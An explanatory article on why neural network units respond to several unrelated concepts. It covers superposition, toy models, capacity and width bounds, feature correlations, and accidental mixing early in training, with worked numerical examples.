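# Why single units in neural networks encode several concepts, and how the concepts can be separated

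## What a mixed unit is

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and no one chooses what each unit will respond to. To find out what a unit does, researchers usually collect the inputs that produce its highest values. Sometimes those inputs share an obvious property, such as containing a curved edge or being in French. Often they fall into several groups with no obvious connection to one another. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, or mixed, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. A concept here is any property of the input or output that a person can describe.

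Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, has long treated mixed units as a central obstacle. Researchers disagree about what causes the mixing and how to undo it. Since autumn 2026, they have also disagreed about how much mixing occurs in the neurons of current language models.

### Neurons, activations and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately, and they hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined.

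The neurons are in the MLP layers. In a toy example, the stream is just two numbers, (3, 1), and the MLP layer has three neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream by its own weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinearity, here the ReLU. The ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Sum | After the ReLU | What it adds to the stream, per unit of activation |
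|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 0) |

A unit's activation is its value on a given input, and the activations of the whole layer form the activation vector, here (2, 0, 1). The layer's output is 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the stream becomes (2, 3). Real models do the same with thousands of neurons, but they rescale the stream first and often use a smoother nonlinearity.

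A direction is a vector in the layer's activation space. We read an activation vector along a direction by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and neuron 3 has an activation of 1. The direction (1, 0, 0) is neuron 1, and the reading along it is 2. The direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) combines neurons 1 and 3, and the reading along it is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. Much of the argument about mixed units is over whether the properties a network represents correspond to single neurons or to combinations like this one.

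### Two documented cases

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in one of its later layers that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and also to cat legs. One might suspect a shared shape, say two bright round things side by side. To test for that, they used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step so as to raise one neuron's activation. Out came the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself, and no common pattern underneath. (Researchers have since offered another reading of this neuron.)

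The standard example from text is a neuron described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). It belongs to a deliberately small language model, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page. These four have no obvious property in common that other text lacks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows two more mixed neurons, one in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

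A list of top-scoring inputs is weak evidence on its own of what a unit represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the top examples for random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for trained neurons. People are good at seeing themes, but they can also miss one that connects inputs that look unrelated. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, whether a unit is "monosemantic" also depends on what one is willing to count as a single feature rather than a composition of related ones. The feature-visualization result is stronger evidence for the cat-and-car neuron than a list of examples would be, because everything in the synthetic image was added to raise the neuron's activation.

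### Where the idea comes from

For about a century, most neuroscience followed the neuron doctrine, the idea that you can understand a brain by finding out what its individual cells respond to. Its successes include the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges.

In early work on artificial networks, Geoffrey Hinton explored representing each concept by a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. His 1981 chapter, *Implementing Semantic Networks in Parallel Hardware*, presented this as an alternative to the more obvious approach of giving every concept its own hardware unit. The scheme became known as distributed representation. In 1986, Paul Smolensky treated units and patterns as two sets of coordinates for the same space, which is close to how researchers now talk about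 directions. On this view, mixed units are an expected part of the scheme.

Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for cells that respond to combinations of task variables. Black and colleagues treat it as another name for polysemanticity, but Shi and colleagues rightly distinguish the two. In the usual mixed-selectivity experiment, every variable has some value on every trial, whereas Korean text and HTTP requests are both absent from most inputs. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013, from recordings in the prefrontal cortex, that nonlinear mixing is useful because it spreads the population's activity over more dimensions, so that a simple weighted sum can tell more conditions apart.

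Mixed units came up in image classifiers when researchers synthesised images to excite a neuron and kept getting jumbles of colours and object parts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, traced part of the problem to neurons that respond to several types of image. The output neuron for "grocery store" must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park, and an image made for both at once shows neither well. To separate the types, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, described each by its activation vector in a late layer, reduced these vectors to two dimensions and grouped the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and started the synthesis from that average. The pictures became far more coherent, with produce in one, a cashier in another and the façade in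 a third. Applied to hidden neurons, the method showed several facets at every layer, and more in the higher ones. The researchers chose the number ten themselves, so the method shows that facets differ but not how many there are.

A grocery store is still one concept, whatever it looks like. *Zoom In* distinguishes neurons that respond to different forms of one concept from neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and later work has mostly kept this distinction. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect dog heads turned either way, built from separate left-facing and right-facing detectors. The essay's glossary calls such neurons multifaceted and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose cases are unrelated, like the cat-and-car neuron. The essay also suggests a cause for the mixing. In a separate circuit of the same network, one layer has a clean car detector, built from detectors for windows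 above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron, and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The mixing there therefore cannot come from a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called it superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

### Mixing without overlap

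Units can be mixed even when a layer has enough of them to give each feature its own. (A feature, unlike a concept, is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it.) Suppose a layer of two units represents two features, A and B. In the simplest arrangement, A uses only the first unit and B only the second. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees puts A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is the rounded square root of one half.

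| Value of A | Value of B | The two units before the turn | The two units after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

After the turn both units change with A and both change with B. Anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them mixed, and would be puzzled that the first goes quiet when A and B arrive together at equal strength. Yet nothing overlaps. The two directions still meet at a right angle, and reading along them returns the original values exactly: from the last row, 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12 gives 2 for A, and −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12 gives 1 for B, up to rounding. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that mixed responses belong to the coordinate system, whereas the angles between features do not depend on it. (A ReLU neuron cannot go below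 zero, so there the same arrangement needs a resting level from which B can push the first neuron down.)

It makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, but there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument for word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents words. If the vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow undo the multiplication, every coordinate changes but the model behaves identically. Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so rotating the activations before a ReLU changes what the layer computes. The neurons therefore form what the paper calls a privileged basis, a set of axes with which features are more likely to align, though alignment is not guaranteed.

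### Polysemanticity and its neighbours

Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit responds to several unrelated things. People often use the word interchangeably with "superposition", which is a claim about how a layer stores its features. In superposition, features lie along overlapping directions but can still be read from them, typically because there are more features than dimensions. Two dimensions can hold two features at right angles, but a third feature must overlap with at least one of them. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be mixed. Neurons can also be mixed without superposition, as when two features lie at right angles to each other but are turned away from the neuron axes. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained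 networks use superposition under some conditions.

"Distributed representation" is a looser term than either. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two ideas that the term covers, using coloured shapes from Thorpe's 1989 comparison of neural codes. In the first case, a network has one unit for "green" and another for "square". A green square activates both, so its representation is distributed, but each unit is monosemantic. Olah calls this composition. In the second case, four on-off units represent 16 coloured shapes, the way four bits represent 16 numbers. Each unit is part of the code for many unrelated shapes, which is superposition at its most extreme. This code is compact, but it can represent only one shape at a time, and most of the colours can't be picked out by a weighted sum of the four units.

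Polysemy is the linguistic term for a word having several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may simply be responding to an ambiguous English word. That explanation doesn't work for the Korean-and-citations neuron. Ambiguous words do lead to mixing in word embeddings, though, because a single vector has to represent every sense of a word. Shi and colleagues report that Arora and colleagues proved in 2018, for a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly the sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Arora and colleagues recovered the sense vectors with sparse coding, a method that rebuilds each vector from a few members of a large learned set.

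### Features as directions

The rotation example took for granted that each feature has a direction and that the contributions add up. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a layer's activation vector is approximately a sum with one term per feature, the feature's current value multiplied by its fixed direction:

activation vector ≈ (value of feature 1 × direction 1) + (value of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

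A feature's value can be a complicated function of the input. For example, "is written in French" is not a weighted sum of letters. Only the last step, from the features' values to the activations, has to be linear.

There is a good engineering argument for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. Any other format would take extra layers to decode. The most famous evidence is older and comes from word embeddings, where Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

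There is also evidence against the strongest claim, that all features are linear. Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar in one layer, without changing their direction, and the network's answer became "cheetah". A direction apparently keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which a single direction with a single value cannot capture. It remains contested whether those circles are basic or arise from several correlated features. Most methods for separating mixed units need only the weaker claim that many features are linear, which has held up well.

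The word "feature" is less well defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature and no neuron is ever mixed. If only properties that people understand count, then anything a network learns before people do is excluded. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, calling the cat-and-car neuron a mixture means that a large enough network would have separate neurons for cats and cars.

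### What mixing gets in the way of

Mixed units make a network harder to explain, monitor and edit. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. An alarm attached to the small language model's neuron could not distinguish a Korean sentence from a bibliography. Researchers often test what a unit does by ablation, which means setting it to zero or to its average and watching the output. Ablating that neuron to weaken the model's handling of Korean would also remove whatever it contributed to dialogue, citations and HTTP requests. Bricken and colleagues argue that with cleanly separated features, one could watch for a particular feature or change the network's behaviour predictably by changing that feature's value.

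How to separate the concepts depends on how we model the mixture. One model treats it as a sum of directions. Several features are active at once, each adds its own vector, and the task is to find the few vectors that make up the total. The other treats the responses as a mixture of groups, much as Nguyen and colleagues sorted their grocery store images. Each input belongs to one group at a time, each group has its own typical range of activations, and the task is to identify the input's group. For the cat-and-car neuron, the two models can look alike as long as each photograph shows only a cat or a car. They differ when a cat is sitting on the bonnet. The sum then has a cat term and a car term, while the group model has to either assign the photograph to one of the two groups or include a third for cats on cars.

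## Storing more concepts than dimensions

A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that handles text could use far more features, including one for every famous person in its training text. If the layer stores the extra features in superposition, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference. The scheme can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so few can interfere at once. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network noisily simulating a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron.

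### The toy model

To find out whether training produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list f of d invented feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands it again:

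h = Wf

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ. The diagonal entries are the strengths with which features contribute to their own outputs, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference between pairs of features. The list b contains one learned constant per feature.

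Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − outputᵢ)²

A feature's importance represents how much it would help with a real task. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

The network learns which features to keep, and with five features of declining importance and two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always active, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, as two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the same network keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse the data.

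The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. Suppose that only feature i is active, with the value 1, and that b is zero. The output for an inactive feature j is then ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ). If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative b can remove small positive interference too, but it also lowers the outputs for active features. The remaining error is mostly on inputs with two or more active features, which quickly become rare as the features get sparser.

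### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case exactly. Two independent on/off features, f₁ and f₂, are each active with probability p = 0.05. The hidden vector is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimates of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
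| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The estimates are wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p² = 0.0025. Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so the readout explains about 95% of it.

A linear readout can only multiply h by one constant and add another. The best such estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when f₁ is active alone and −0.45 when f₂ is active alone. Each feature contributes half of the variance in h, and a linear readout can't separate the two contributions, so the best one explains exactly 50% of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

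Sharing the dimension gives a total error over both features of 2p² = 0.005. Keeping f₁ perfectly and always reading f₂ as zero would give an error of p = 0.05, ten times as much. Guessing the average of f₂ instead of zero lowers that only to 0.0475. Sharing gives a smaller error than the zero guess whenever p is below one half.

Researchers often test for features with a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect a property chosen in advance. In this example, a probe would do poorly on two features that the layer stores and that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low probe score does not show that a feature is missing.

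### Sudden changes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse both features were and how important the second was compared with the first. There are three natural solutions: keep the first feature, keep the second, or put them in opposite directions. Each solution's expected loss changes smoothly as the features become sparser, but the best solution switches where two of the loss curves cross. There, the second feature jumps from being dropped to sharing the dimension, or from sharing it to having it alone. These jumps appeared both in the calculation and in the trained networks, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes such as freezing.

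The calculation compares only those three candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without b and found one more regime. When both features are important and often active, the network can represent them along the same direction, each with a weight of about 0.71, so it can't distinguish them.

These hidden numbers are not neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. When features were active between roughly 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons still had one feature each and the other two shared three features. At 8% or below, all five responded to more than one feature. This directly shows that sparse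 data can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones. One weakness, which Elhage and colleagues point out, is that the network doesn't need the hidden ReLU, because it only has to reproduce its input. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network learns large positive values for it, which keep the neurons in the range where they behave linearly.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The toy model arranges many equally important features into small geometric groups. Elhage and colleagues gave it 400 features and 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. Over a wide range of sparsities, the network stored almost exactly two features per dimension, in opposite pairs. At other sparsities, it formed triangles and pentagons in a plane, and tetrahedra and eight-cornered shapes in three dimensions. The groups tend to lie at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the others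 in its own group.

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons confined to a sphere spread out when they repel one another. They also change abruptly. If one of the five features in a regular pentagon is made sparser, the other four move closer to it. Once it is about 2.5 times sparser than they are, the pentagon changes into two opposite pairs and the fifth feature disappears. The researchers thought the pattern almost too elegant and suspected that some of it was peculiar to the toy model. Other toy models have since produced different shapes, which confirms their suspicion.

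A triangle of three directions illustrates what such a group can and cannot store. The directions have length 1 and lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose the feature values are never negative and b is zero.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
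| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero. An input with no active features also produces a zero vector, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

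The middle rows fail for a different reason. The ReLU readout loses information that the layer has kept. Two equal features come back at half strength, and when one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one comes back as zero. But the hidden vector still determines both values, because every point in the plane is a sum of at most two of the three directions, with positive weights, in exactly one way. A readout that searched for that sum would return (2, 1, 0) without error.

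### How much overlap is unavoidable

When features outnumber dimensions, their total overlap has a simple lower bound. The dot products of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions form a d-by-d matrix, G = WᵀW, where the columns of W are the directions. The derivation, which Shi and colleagues trace to classical frame theory, takes four steps.

1. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, because each direction has length 1. The diagonal therefore adds up to d, and so do the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal axes.
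2. At most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero, because G is built from vectors with only m dimensions.
3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when each of them is d/m, which gives m × (d/m)² = d²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for d of this total. The rest is the overlap between different directions, with each pair counted twice:

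total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the regular pentagon meets it. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.31, and two at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.81. The squares of these four dot products add up to 1.5, which gives 7.5 across all five directions. Training can't reduce the total overlap below this without shrinking or dropping a feature, so it can only move the overlap to where it does less damage.

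The bound also helps to explain why the toy model without a ReLU never uses superposition. Suppose the features vary independently and equally around zero, and a linear readout reads each one along its own direction. The expected total error is then the total squared overlap times the variance of one feature, which is at least 7.5 variances for five features in a plane. Choosing the reading directions separately can reduce the error, but never below d − m variances, here 3. Keeping two features at right angles and ignoring the other three also gives an error of exactly 3 variances, so overlap gives a linear readout no advantage when the features are independent.

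In high dimensions the individual overlaps can be tiny, even though their total is large. The bound implies that the largest single overlap must be at least the square root of (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.03. If any two directions may overlap by up to a fixed small amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These small overlaps become a problem when many features are active together, because they add up.

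### Capacity as a budget

Which features get a dimension, which share and which go without? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a question of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Three features with 2/3 each use up the two dimensions of the plane. In an opposite pair each feature has 1/2, and in a pentagon 2/5. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

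When capacity is divided optimally, a little more of it would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if extra capacity beyond that would still reduce the loss by more than this amount. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less. As a result, many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only those in between produce mixed units.

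Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that predicts a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. In this network, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. Features share only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Even then, only features of intermediate importance share, though the range of importance widens as kurtosis rises. For example, a feature that is zero 95% of the time, and otherwise takes one of two values of equal size and opposite sign, has a kurtosis of 20. By their formula, features with this kurtosis share if their importance is between about 10% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a whole dimension.

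This network forms one large block of features that interfere with one another, whereas the ReLU network in the first toy model formed small polygons. The capacity budget therefore seems to be a more general idea than the pentagons. But capacity describes only how the feature directions are arranged. A feature with a capacity of 2/3 may be easy or hard to read, depending on the readout and on which other features are active.

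### How wide a layer must be

The practical limit on superposition is the number of features active at once, k. The required width grows with k at a rate that depends on the readout.

The strictest case is a single linear map that has to recover every combination of k active features, each to within a fixed error ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, proved that a width of order k² log d is enough and roughly necessary, with a lower bound of order (k²/log k) × log(d/k). The total number of features, d, appears only inside a logarithm, so adding candidate features requires little extra width, but doubling the number that are active together takes about four times the width.

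The k² comes from limiting interference between features. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε of interference to any reading. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so reducing the overlap to ε/k requires a width of about k²/ε². The logarithm accounts for the extra width needed to make sure that no pair among all d features overlaps by more than ε/k.

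The harder half of the proof shows that carefully chosen directions could not do much better. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer much narrower than the bound, any sufficiently large set of features must contain a pair that interfere with each other by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k features interfere this much with a single feature. At least k of them push its reading the same way, so when an input activates exactly k of those, the reading is off by more than ε.

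Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not change this growth with k. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU raised the explained variance from 50% to 95%. The theorem is about readouts that must be correct on every combination, while the 95% is an average over inputs in which the two features are rarely active together.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a layer stores a feature from the direction along which a later layer should read it. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Reading along (1, −1) recovers "cat", since its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. Reading along (0, 1) recovers "happy". To keep features separate, each reading direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions. The storage directions can be close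 together, as long as the reading directions can differ from them in direction and length.

A less restricted readout needs much less width. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, searches all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed hidden vector for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Classical results from 2006 show that for suitable directions, including random ones, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination exactly. The required width now grows linearly with k, up to a logarithmic factor. This kind of search would have recovered the features in the middle rows of the triangle table. But it takes many steps, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum and a nonlinearity.

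The required width also falls if the readout doesn't have to work for every combination of active features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses random directions and requires a linear readout to succeed with high probability on whichever set of features is active. For d features with k active, a width of order k log d is then enough. With 100,000 features, ten of them active, an error tolerance of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 1,350. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use needs about 22,000 to work for every combination at once.

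For a trained network, the average case is probably more relevant, because most combinations of features never appear in its inputs. But Vompa's guarantee requires directions drawn at random, without regard to which features occur together, and training does not choose them that way. All these results also assume that whoever designs the readout knows the directions, which researchers usually have to learn from data. The results cover only storage, and Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features in superposition takes far more neurons than storing features does.

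### Features that occur together

Most of these models use independent features, but features in real data occur in groups, as when fur, ears and eyes appear in the same photograph. Elhage and colleagues tested a few simple cases. When two features always occurred together, the network placed them at right angles if it had enough room and side by side if it had less. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction for their sum. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. This last result fits the earlier guess that cars and dogs can share neurons in InceptionV1 because they seldom appear in the same picture.

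*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same toy model on features with realistic correlations. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input recorded only which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this list and then rebuild it. Because the researchers knew every feature, they could check exactly where the network stored each one.

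One study found that interference between concepts can help. Its network stored "December" and "Christmas", which often occur together, along similar directions. When both are present, "December" correctly raises the reading for "Christmas". When a passage names all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the list does not activate it.

"Beatles" is a more extreme case. Given that word alone as input, the network could barely reconstruct it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The network was partly reconstructing the word from others that usually appear with it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", the negative b and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. A single feature can therefore be subject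 to both helpful and harmful interference.

The 50% limit on linear readouts in the one-dimensional example does not apply to correlated features either. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear readout on the twelve months, and it explained 98% of their variance, although no two months were at right angles. They call this linear superposition, and they call it "non-linear superposition" when only a nonlinear readout can recover the features. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, using a recovery threshold of 0.5, they counted 522 words in linear superposition, which were the most frequent ones, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition.

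Which kind dominates depends partly on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each stored direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it relies on correlations, it can project the data onto its m main directions, and the squared weights add up to only m. A strong penalty or a narrow layer favours the use of correlations. In the word experiment, related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back.

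Two directions can therefore overlap either because their features often occur together or because they almost never do and so can share a dimension. The experiment may also help explain why language models represent the months of the year in a circle. Neighbouring months are mentioned together more often than distant ones, and this alone was enough to arrange the twelve month directions in a circle, without a single "month" feature that takes circular values.

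That explanation does not cover every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using data in which the numbers had no correlations. A circle still appeared, because the network computes with the sine and cosine of an angle. To tell the two cases apart, they suggest checking whether the geometry matches how often the features occur together. This is easy in a toy model but hard in a language model whose features are unknown. Their model is also simple. It ignores word order, reads every feature along the direction that stores it, and reproduces its input instead of predicting text. They have no general theory of when helpful interference will outweigh the filtering kind.

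### Interference in whole models

If superposition is common, interference should affect how models behave. One possible effect is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. When directions overlap, an attacker can change many unrelated features a little, and the interference adds up in the reading of an important one. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition set in and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to extend this to real networks because adversarial examples have other good explanations that do not involve superposition.

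Interference between features may also help explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025, in work reviewed by Shi and colleagues. If a layer with m dimensions represents far more than m features, and their directions are spread roughly evenly, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m. If the loss comes mainly from interference, it should fall in proportion to 1/m, so that doubling the width halves it. The results of simulations with a toy model matched this prediction.

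Liu and colleagues then fitted the relation between loss and width in open-weight language models. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted value of 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width cuts this part of the loss by 47% instead of 50%.

The match is suggestive, but it supports only a narrower version of the headline claim. The prediction holds only if feature frequencies do not fall too steeply from common features to rare ones. With a steeper fall, the toy model gives a different exponent, which depends on the frequencies. To test the idea on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps in the final layer, which turns the residual stream into next-token predictions. Token frequencies are in the range that the theory needs. Nobody has a list of the features in the intermediate layers, and whether neurons there show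 superposition at all is a separate dispute. A similar exponent could also have some other cause. A stronger test would change the overlaps or the feature frequencies in a model of fixed size and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

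## Other causes of mixed units

A shortage of dimensions forces features to share neurons, but neurons can also be mixed in a layer with more than enough dimensions, as the 45-degree rotation showed. Unrelated features can end up in the same neuron by chance at the start of training. A neuron can take part in computing many functions at once. A neuron that responds to one concept can also start responding to neighbouring ones as training continues. The right remedy depends on the cause. Widening a layer, for example, relieves a shortage of dimensions but reduces accidental mixing only slowly.

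### Accidents at the start of training

Training begins from random weights, so by chance one unit responds to a given feature slightly more than the other units do. Training amplifies this difference until the unit represents the feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that the same unit can start with the strongest response to two unrelated features and end up representing both, even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

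An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a variant of the storage toy model. The network has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n, and its output is ReLU(WᵀWf). Every training input has exactly one active feature, with the value 1. The researchers added a penalty on the absolute values of the hidden activations, with strength λ, which rewards the network for using few units per feature. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i and |wᵢ| is its length, the loss is

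loss = Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of wᵢ's entries)]

where the inner sum runs over all the other features. The part with |wᵢ|² pulls every direction towards length 1. The ReLU part pushes apart any two directions that meet at less than 90 degrees. The penalty pushes every nonzero entry towards zero with the same force. Mixed units then arise in three steps.

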